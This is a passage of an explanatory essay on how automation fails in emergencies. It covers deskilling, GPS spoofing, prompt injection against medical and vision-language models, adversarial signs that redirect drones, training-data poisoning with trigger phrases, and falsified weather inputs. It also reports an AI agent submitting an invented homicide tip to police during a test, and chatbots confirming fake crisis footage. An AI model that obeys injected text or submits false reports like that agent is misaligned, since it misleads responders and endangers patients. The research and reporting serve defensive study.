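The Air France 447 accident involved three problems that need different remedies. A skill that has faded needs practice, and one that was never learned needs better initial training. A skilled person who does not understand the situation at handover needs time and better information. Missing training explains more of the accident than faded skill does, because the co-pilots had never learned to fly by hand at that altitude. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he had not seen how the emergency began, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything.

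### Skill that fades

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Without earlier scores for comparison, the experiment cannot prove that these abilities had declined, but it suggests that practising hand flying alone would not be enough.

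*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared Polish doctors' performance before and after automation. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The study examined records from four centres that, in late 2021, introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others.

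The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

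This was an observational study with no comparison group of centres that never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. One centre, where detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, accounts for about half the decline. Its rate may have been unusually high at first and then returned to normal. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

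Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they could lose much skill in three months. They may have searched less attentively after getting used to the software's prompts. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

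A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates below are not directly comparable between countries.

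| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced Norwegian doctors. The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one. But its best estimate is a much smaller decline, and its prospective design makes it the stronger study.

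*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, reports that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who already detected many adenomas improved. The study took place at one centre, and its team included developers of the software. Together, the three studies make a large, general loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely, but a smaller loss, or one limited to some clinics, remains possible.

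### Skill that people never acquire

Trainees who use AI from the start might never develop a skill that their older colleagues have. This is harder to detect than the loss of an existing skill, because the trainees have no better past performance to compare against.

Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI period as before it (odds ratio 1.03). Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as neither a gain nor a loss of skill. But the two periods were about 17 months apart on average, and one might expect trainees to improve in that time. The AI may have done no harm, or it may have slowed their learning. Telling which would require a comparison group of trainees who never used it. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

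### How long a handover takes

Someone who takes over also needs to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an automatic system fails without warning, the person taking over has no time to do this.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only for the average driver would leave slower ones too little time.

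Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are able to drive well. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

The difference was even greater on Air France 447. The pilot flying took the controls almost at once, and his colleague identified the loss of speed readings within 11 seconds, but neither understood the stall in the four minutes that followed. So no single takeover time covers every emergency. Designers have to allow enough time for a person to notice the failure, understand it and act before serious harm becomes unavoidable.

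Bainbridge concluded that a system has to respond automatically to failures that develop within seconds. It can shut itself down if doing so is cheap and simple. But an aircraft cannot shut down in flight, and a driverless car that stops may block a road until overloaded remote staff can help.

### The safety record and the value of drills

The strongest reply to Bainbridge is that flying has become far safer as automation has spread. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torra estimated that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, air traffic control and training also contributed, so the improvement is not all due to automation. Still, an aircraft that normally prevents its pilots from stalling it probably avoids some accidents that would have happened under manual control.

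The low average risk is a good reason to keep the automation, and Bainbridge did not argue for removing it. But people may still be unprepared for the rare flight on which it fails.

The same trade-off applies to colonoscopy. A meta-analysis of 20 trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If unaided detection fell by 6 points, AI would still increase total detection if doctors used it in more than about 43% of procedures. However, the doctors in those trials may already have become less vigilant when working without AI, which would exaggerate its measured benefit. If their unaided detection had already fallen by the full 6 points, AI would raise detection only 2.1 points above the original level, and doctors would have to use it in more than about 74% of procedures to increase total detection. AI could therefore improve detection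 overall but leave patients worse off whenever it was unavailable.

Drills can reduce this problem, but predictable ones may not prepare people for unexpected emergencies. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner and colleagues, 2013) reports that 18 airline pilots responded well to stalls and other emergencies when these happened as they had in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied more. BEA criticised the simulator sessions held before the Air France 447 crash because crews largely knew which failures to expect.

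Surprise exercises are therefore likely to be more useful than rehearsed ones. But they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For endoscopists, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The proposal is sensible and easy to try, though the Polish and Norwegian studies did not test whether such sessions preserve skill.

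### Dispatch and emergency medicine

There is very little direct evidence from emergency work. Sánchez searched in July and August 2026 for studies of how doctors perform without AI after using it, and found only the Polish study. The search missed the Norwegian trial, but both studies concerned colonoscopy.

Researchers have raised concerns about the loss of diagnostic reasoning in emergency medicine but have not yet measured it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* and warned that trainees might come to depend on chatbots for answers. They also described how language models can create practice cases about poisonings, blocked airways and other emergencies that trainees may rarely see, which could build skill. The evidence for this comes largely from pilot and proof-of-concept studies, and good results in a simulation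 would not guarantee better care.

The Copenhagen trial could not have detected a loss of skill, because the same dispatchers handled the calls in both groups. If months of alerts had made them less attentive, they would have performed worse whether or not an alert was visible. A service could check for such a loss by measuring how often dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests, first before installing the software and again later during periods when it is off.

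Tools that take over routine calls leave call-takers with a larger share of serious calls, which could give experienced staff more practice at the hardest part of the job. However, new staff might lose the simpler calls on which they learn to question a caller and enter an address quickly. A call centre that automates most of its routine work may therefore need to set aside some routine calls for trainees.

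## Deliberate manipulation of a tool's inputs

Practice prepares staff for accidental errors, but an attacker can cause errors on purpose and choose when they happen. A tool's ordinary error rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger. If a tool fails on one input in 10,000, that input will rarely come up by chance during a disaster, but an attacker can find it in advance and wait for a disaster to use it.

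| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | What the tool then does | Why an emergency makes checking harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals | A transmitter within range | Works from a false position | A crew may have seconds to react and no view of the ground |
| Text and images | Something the model will read, such as a message, scan or sign | Follows the attacker's words | Staff have little time to compare the answer with the original |
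| Training data | Pages or files that the developer collects | Repeats a falsehood or misbehaves on a chosen cue | Nothing in the case at hand looks suspicious |
| Shared observations | Measurements that feed a forecast | Invents or hides a storm | Waiting to see who is right uses up the warning time |

### False satellite signals

Satellite navigation signals are weak, so a transmitter can interfere with them fairly easily, according to a risk assessment by the airline association IATA. Franklin (2026) explains in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for Europe's aviation safety agency, that jamming blocks the signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. A crew can notice jamming because the receiver usually loses its position, but a spoofed receiver may keep showing a plausible position.

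An aircraft's terrain warning system compares the plane's position with a stored map of the ground. If that position is false, the system checks the wrong part of the map and may tell the crew to pull up when the plane is at a safe height. These false warnings have become more frequent near conflict zones, according to Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*. The system can also fail to warn the crew as the plane approaches a mountain. Coen George, vice-president of the Dutch pilots' association, considers missing warnings just as dangerous as false ones, according to The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025).

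Spoofing is now routine. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted an average of 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025, according to the pilot training company FlightSafety. IATA figures cited in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* show 193% more reported spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, and 67% more jamming. Pilots may have become better at recognising and reporting spoofing, so the true increase could be smaller.

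A workgroup on spoofing found that terrain warning systems do not work correctly after spoofing, even once the true signal returns, according to a summary on the website of the UN aviation agency ICAO. The group ranked this as its greatest safety concern and called the number of false alerts "astounding". It also warned that crews increasingly treat the risk as normal. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* adds that lower confidence in the aircraft's systems can delay pilots' reactions.

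Suppose, using invented numbers, that crews normally get two terrain warnings in 100,000 flights and one of them is real. If spoofing adds 98 false warnings, only one warning in 100 is real. Pulling up is still the right choice, because a crash does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless climb. But, like the students in the alarm experiments, a crew that has heard many false warnings may hesitate at the real one.

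Pilots can safely dismiss a warning if they can confirm by other means that no high ground is near, for example when cruising far above the tallest mountains. They have much less evidence during a low approach at night. Franklin describes crews cross-checking several navigation sources and reverting to conventional methods, but this adds work at a busy moment. Crews may not know at first whether the fault is in their own aircraft or affects the whole area.

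GPS interference has already affected at least one emergency flight. On 14 May 2026, a medical evacuation plane crashed into the Capitan Mountains at night while approaching Ruidoso, New Mexico. A nearby military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). FlightSafety reports that the accident was fatal and that the investigators' preliminary report mentions the jamming. A preliminary report does not establish the cause, and the exercise was neither spoofing nor an attack on the plane. Medical flights are especially vulnerable to losing navigation because they often can't wait for daylight or better weather.

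Airlines' overall safety record suggests that crews usually cope. IATA (2026) counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. But there were only 51 accidents in the year, so a small increase in collisions with high ground might not show up in these totals.

Authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a signal, would make spoofing harder. Europe's Galileo system has recently introduced it, but authentication cannot stop jamming, and older receivers may not support it. In November 2026, the US congressional audit office, GAO, concluded in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that the country's aviation regulator needs to do more to protect flight communications from spoofing and jamming.

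### Why a language model follows hidden instructions

Well-written conventional software keeps commands apart from data. If someone types a command into the name field of a hospital form, the software stores it as a name and doesn't run it. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and any attached document as one sequence of text, and bases its reply on all of it. Training teaches the model to prioritize the developer's rules, but this is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

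*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes prompt injection as input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides it in something the model will read, such as a web page or a clinical note, and the user may never see it.

A model cannot ignore every instruction in a document, because users often need it to act on them. A patient might ask a chatbot to explain a discharge letter that says when to return to hospital. An attacker can also insert a false fact instead of an instruction. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study of nine models and more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false medical claims from realistic hospital notes. Even a relative's sincere but mistaken reassurance can shift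 a chatbot's advice, as the ChatGPT Health test showed.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per model with a hidden instruction and three times without. Some of the instructions cited invented research to make a dangerous drug seem safe.

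The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%) and in four of 108 without one. With an injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed every time, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36 conversations. The unsafe advice was still present two turns later in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection, so follow-up questions often did not correct it.

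In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on three leading models. The injected text led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs of each model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it without the attack. Because there were so few runs, five failures out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 48%.

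The refined attack assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had altered the message on its way to the model. Someone with that much control could change the answer on the patient's screen without fooling the model, so the experiment is better evidence of the models' weakness than of what this attacker would gain.

Indirect injection is more worrying because the attacker only has to put text where the tool will find it. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, it is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. Lee and colleagues did not test indirect injection, so their success rates may not apply to it.

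### Hidden text in scans and surgical video

Attackers could plausibly use medical images, because hospitals often receive them from outside clinics. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attacks on four models using images from 18 cancer patients. They put misleading instructions in the written prompt, in the image itself or in the preceding image. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. The miss rate of the most resistant model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from 17% to 57%.

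Some of the text in the images was so faint or small that a person would probably overlook it. This text had less effect on the Claude models than more visible text did, but visibility made little difference to GPT-4o or Reka Core. The attacker would need access to the images before the hospital's system read them, but not to the model. A doctor could still see the tumour on the scan, although a hurried one might look less carefully after reading that the organ was healthy.

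An operation leaves even less time for checking. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short surgical videos. In one experiment, the models had to detect bleeding in ten clips while a label on the video falsely said there was none.

| Model | Bleeding detected, no attack | Bleeding detected, false label |
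|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% |

In the reverse attack, a label falsely reported bleeding, and Qwen's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. A surgeon would normally notice either mistake by looking at the patient, so the danger is greatest when the bleeding is outside the surgeon's view or the team has come to rely on the alert.

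Newer models may resist manipulation better, but the evidence is mixed. Across all the surgical tasks, a false label that stayed on screen cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 74% to 22%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50% and sometimes warned that the label did not match the video. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also recommended thalidomide in all five of Lee and colleagues' runs. None of these three medical studies tested a model released in 2026, so they don't show how well current models resist manipulation.

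### How well defences against injection work

Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check for malicious content, and combining the two. None of these measures significantly helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy may have failed because it shared the first one's weakness, which would be another common-cause failure. A different kind of check, such as conventional software that searches images for text, is less likely to fail in the same way.

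Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably protect it from manipulation. When attacked in the surgical test, Qwen detected 67% of the bleeding if it first assessed the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity, compared with 42% if it did not. The same steps lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's detection rate from 50% to 37%. The false label also distorted the intermediate steps, so a person reading the reasoning could have found it consistent even though it was wrong.

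No filter catches everything, so it also makes sense to limit what an attack can achieve. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved documents come from and isolating them from the rest of the system. An emergency service could also let outside text raise a case's urgency but allow only a person to lower it. This would protect patients from hidden text that makes their case seem less serious, though an attacker could still create false emergencies and overload the staff.

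All the medical attacks described here were simulations. They show that the models are vulnerable, but not how often anyone attacks hospitals this way or how many patients such attacks harm.

### Signs that misdirect drones and vehicles

Some experimental drones and cars use a model that interprets camera images and chooses the next action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a readable sign could control that choice. They designed signs using a computer search, then tested them on images not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

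| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL, an open model, was easier to confuse even without a sign, so adding signs had less effect. In a simulated emergency landing without signs, the drone chose the clear roof every time. When the researchers put a sign on a dangerous neighbouring roof covered in debris, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

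The team also tested a small robot car with another vehicle in its path. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go forward in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with one at the side. In one case, the model's written reasoning included the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

This attack is more practical than many laboratory attacks because the attacker needs no access to the vehicle's computers. But Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the vehicle's task and the instructions given to its model, and could query the same model beforehand. In the robot test, the model's command determined whether the car moved. A vehicle with a separate obstacle detector that can always apply the brakes would probably have stopped anyway.

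Disasters make the problem harder because they bring temporary signs. A car in an evacuation zone may need to obey a handwritten notice that a bridge has collapsed, so ignoring unfamiliar signs would also be dangerous. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text from images, training models to resist misleading signs and developing defences with mathematical guarantees, but did not test any of these. Until such methods have proved reliable, a sign should be able to make a vehicle more cautious but not override evidence of an obstacle.

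### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act long before an emergency by planting false material where a developer will collect training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with false medical text. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, yet the model scored normally on standard medical benchmarks. A hospital that relied on those benchmarks would have missed this modest increase.

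Poisoning can seem harder than it is when the poisoned text is measured as a percentage of the training data, because a tiny share of a huge dataset may still be a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They planted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

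For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

A token is a word or part of a word. If the same pattern held for even larger models, an attacker would not need to plant more material as datasets grew.

Gibberish is a much simpler result than convincing but dangerous advice, and any user would notice it. Similar results also appeared in a later stage of training, where poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. But the largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the planted behaviour. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters.

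Triggers are a particular concern for emergency tools because a poisoned model behaves normally without them. Ordinary tests would probably miss the trigger, just as they can miss failures in rare emergencies. Staff who saw the bad advice would also have no suspicious document to find.

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that compares a model's medical claims with a knowledge graph, a structured database of established medical relationships. It detected 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would fall if harmful answers were rarer in normal use than in the test. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe ones. At the same rates, only about 4% of its flags would be correct if one answer in 100 were harmful.

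The check could still be useful if a flag triggered a quick second look rather than blocking the answer. It would probably be weaker on advice about timing, because saying that a patient can wait until tomorrow may be dangerous without contradicting any fact about a drug or disease.

### Altered weather observations

Weather models depend on measurements from satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations in many countries. Forecasters first merge these into a single description of the atmosphere on a global grid. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested whether small changes to the values on that grid could make GenCast, an AI model from Google, produce wrong forecasts.

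The researchers chose 100 populated places and random dates in 2022, then altered the grid from two days before each date. On average, increasing the noise in the data by about 0.08% produced a false forecast of extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. With the largest change they allowed, 0.25%, the forecast wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second, enough to change a forecast of a calm day into one of a hurricane. They estimated that someone who controlled a single satellite could make changes this large.

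An attack that hides a disaster from a forecast could do more harm than one that invents a disaster. In reruns of past events, the attack removed the heavy rain forecast from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, and moved Hurricane Katrina's forecast landfall away from New Orleans. The false forecasts developed plausibly, with Amphan releasing its rain over the sea before reaching land.

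The changes were too small for a statistical test to detect reliably. Even a test with perfect knowledge of the normal errors would have caught only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. Larger changes are easier to find. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) also describes targeted changes that misled an AI weather model, but notes that a meteorologist could readily notice the inconsistencies if the attacker did not limit them. Random errors of a similar kind barely affected that model's forecasts, so performing well with noisy data does not prove that a model can resist an attack.

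A real attack would be considerably harder than the experiment. Imgrund and colleagues changed the merged grid directly, whereas someone who controlled a satellite could change only its measurements, and merging them with other data might weaken or distort the effect. The attacker would also need a copy of the forecasting model, though developers have published many of the leading ones. Because weather services issue new forecasts several times a day, the attacker would have to keep falsifying the measurements. The researchers see this as a threat from governments and other well-resourced groups rather than ordinary criminals. Their tests used past weather data, and they report no attack on a live forecast.

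A physics-based model is a useful backup here too, because changes designed to fool an AI model would probably affect it much less. Both models have to run every time. If the physics-based model ran only when the AI model forecast extreme weather, it would not run when the changes had hidden a storm. Imgrund and colleagues object that a disagreement between the models would not show which forecast is wrong, since the AI model sometimes spots a real storm first.

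That is a fair objection, but a disagreement could still prompt forecasters to check radar and satellite images, where an existing hurricane is hard to hide. A false change in its predicted path would be harder to detect, and a city that has to begin evacuating two days ahead cannot wait to see where the storm goes. Imgrund and colleagues would delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data. Given how well these models have forecast recent hurricanes, running them alongside physics-based models seems better than giving them up because of an attack that researchers have only simulated.

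## False reports and chatbot errors during a crisis

During a crisis, anyone with a phone can post a false picture that goes straight to the people who have to act. Image generators have made convincing fakes much easier to produce. Chatbots can also mislead people, without anyone intending it, by answering questions about an event before the facts are clear.

### The Lancaster bridge picture

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. Nobody reported any damage, but a picture that seemed to show a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster soon spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K.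 Bridge Collapse* (2025).

The engineers found the bridge intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services. A Network Rail spokesperson complained of a "completely unnecessary delay to passengers at a cost to the taxpayer" and of extra work for frontline staff, but did not say how much it cost.

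Two weeks later, the picture's origin was still unverified and nobody had opened a formal investigation, according to CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). AI is the suspected source, though someone skilled with ordinary photo software could have made a similar fake. AI lets people without that skill make one in minutes, while the earthquake is recent enough for the damage to be believable.

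### Why stopping the trains was right

Network Rail did not have to believe the picture to stop the trains, though Misbar wrote that it fell for the hoax. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like an unconfirmed call from a member of the public. In such cases, staff slow or stop trains and send someone to look while they check cameras, drivers' reports and structural sensors, according to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025).

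An invented example shows how little evidence can justify a stop. Suppose a needless stop costs £100,000, and running trains over a bridge as badly damaged as the one in the picture would do £100 million of harm on average, including deaths. Stopping is then better if the chance of damage is above about one in 1,000. Suppose also that one such picture in 50 shows real damage, and that software for detecting fakes correctly classifies 95% of real pictures and 95% of fake ones.

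| What the railway knows | Chance of real damage | Expected harm if trains run | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Only the picture | 1 in 50 | £2 million | Stop |
| The software labels the picture fake | About 1 in 930 | About £107,000 | Stop, narrowly |
| An engineer has found no damage | 1 in 1 million | £100 | Run |

Even with fairly accurate software, the bridge would still have needed an inspection. Such software also tests only the picture. A genuine photograph may show a different bridge, and an edited one may exaggerate real damage.

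Hoaxes are still a serious problem because posting another fake picture costs almost nothing, while stopping trains is expensive. If fakes followed every tremor, so few pictures might be real that stopping trains for each one would no longer be worthwhile. Faster checks would help. If a camera let staff rule out damage in ten minutes instead of 90, and the cost of a stop fell in proportion, stopping would be worthwhile even if the chance that a picture was real were only one in 9,000.

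### The false tip in Philadelphia

AI agents can also send false reports that nobody asked for. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model generated example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

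The tip described a sighting of "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty. Police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The company thinks the model was producing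 example text rather than trying to deceive anyone.

The police have the better argument about the delay. If the tip had reached a detective, he could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, and only Anthropic could have told him that. The tip was marked as spam partly by luck. A filter strict enough to catch every anonymous tip would also discard tips from real witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

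There is time to correct a false report about an old murder case, but responders would act on a report of a gas leak or a trapped child within minutes, so the developer has to stop the agent before it submits the form. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### How accurate chatbots are as events unfold

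Many people now ask chatbots whether a report or picture is real. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to two AI services, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Users tag Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, beneath a post and usually get a public reply within seconds (*Fact-check?*, 2026).

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 was an early test of people's habit of asking chatbots to verify reports. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined nearly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June, and almost half dealt with misinformation and verification. One AI-generated video that supposedly showed the wreckage of Tel Aviv's airport was seen 6.8 million times, and Grok replied 312 times to users who asked about it.

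At first, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also reported that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Its accuracy improved after a community note (a correction written by X users) appeared under the post. Grok cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, but a few later replies still treated it as real.

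Someone who asked only once could not see this inconsistency. If the replies were independent, asking twice would have produced contradictory answers about whether the video was real 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69) and two wrong answers about 10% of the time. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* found similar contradictions in Grok's answers about an AI-generated video during a later war with Iran.

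The 31% comes from a single, unusually popular fake, so it is not Grok's general error rate. In a broader comparison of 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a lower figure for Grok, about 54%, from Renault, Mosleh and Rand. Most of the disagreement therefore probably reflects posts that are hard to judge. But the comparison did not focus on emergencies, so it does not show how well Grok performs in the first hours of one.

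Newer chatbots have made similar mistakes. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini about claims it was about to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow's central station as a missile attack on Tel Aviv, and Grok and two of the Gemini models mistook a gas explosion in Russia for a fire in Belfast.

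Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. Dismissing real footage could be more dangerous than believing a fake, because it could lead people to ignore a genuine picture of a fire approaching them.

Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and supplied links to posts rather than the images themselves. The point about links is fair, since a model that cannot open an image can judge it only from the surrounding text. Google objected that the models were out of date and said its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. The retest is weaker evidence because Full Fact's corrections were online by then, and Full Fact had found that chatbots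 often improved once they could cite them.

The evidence from the Bondi Beach shooting is more anecdotal. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event in Sydney and killed 15 people. Ahmed al Ahmed, a shopkeeper, wrestled a gun from one of them. Grok repeatedly credited a non-existent man named Edward Crabtree instead, according to the Australian Computer Society. It also falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). These accounts list Grok's errors but don't count its correct answers, so they don't show how often it misled people.

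None of these tests included a request for directions out of a burning town. Wrong advice about which road is open would be more dangerous than a wrong name, and the correct answer could change within minutes.

### Why the first hours are hardest

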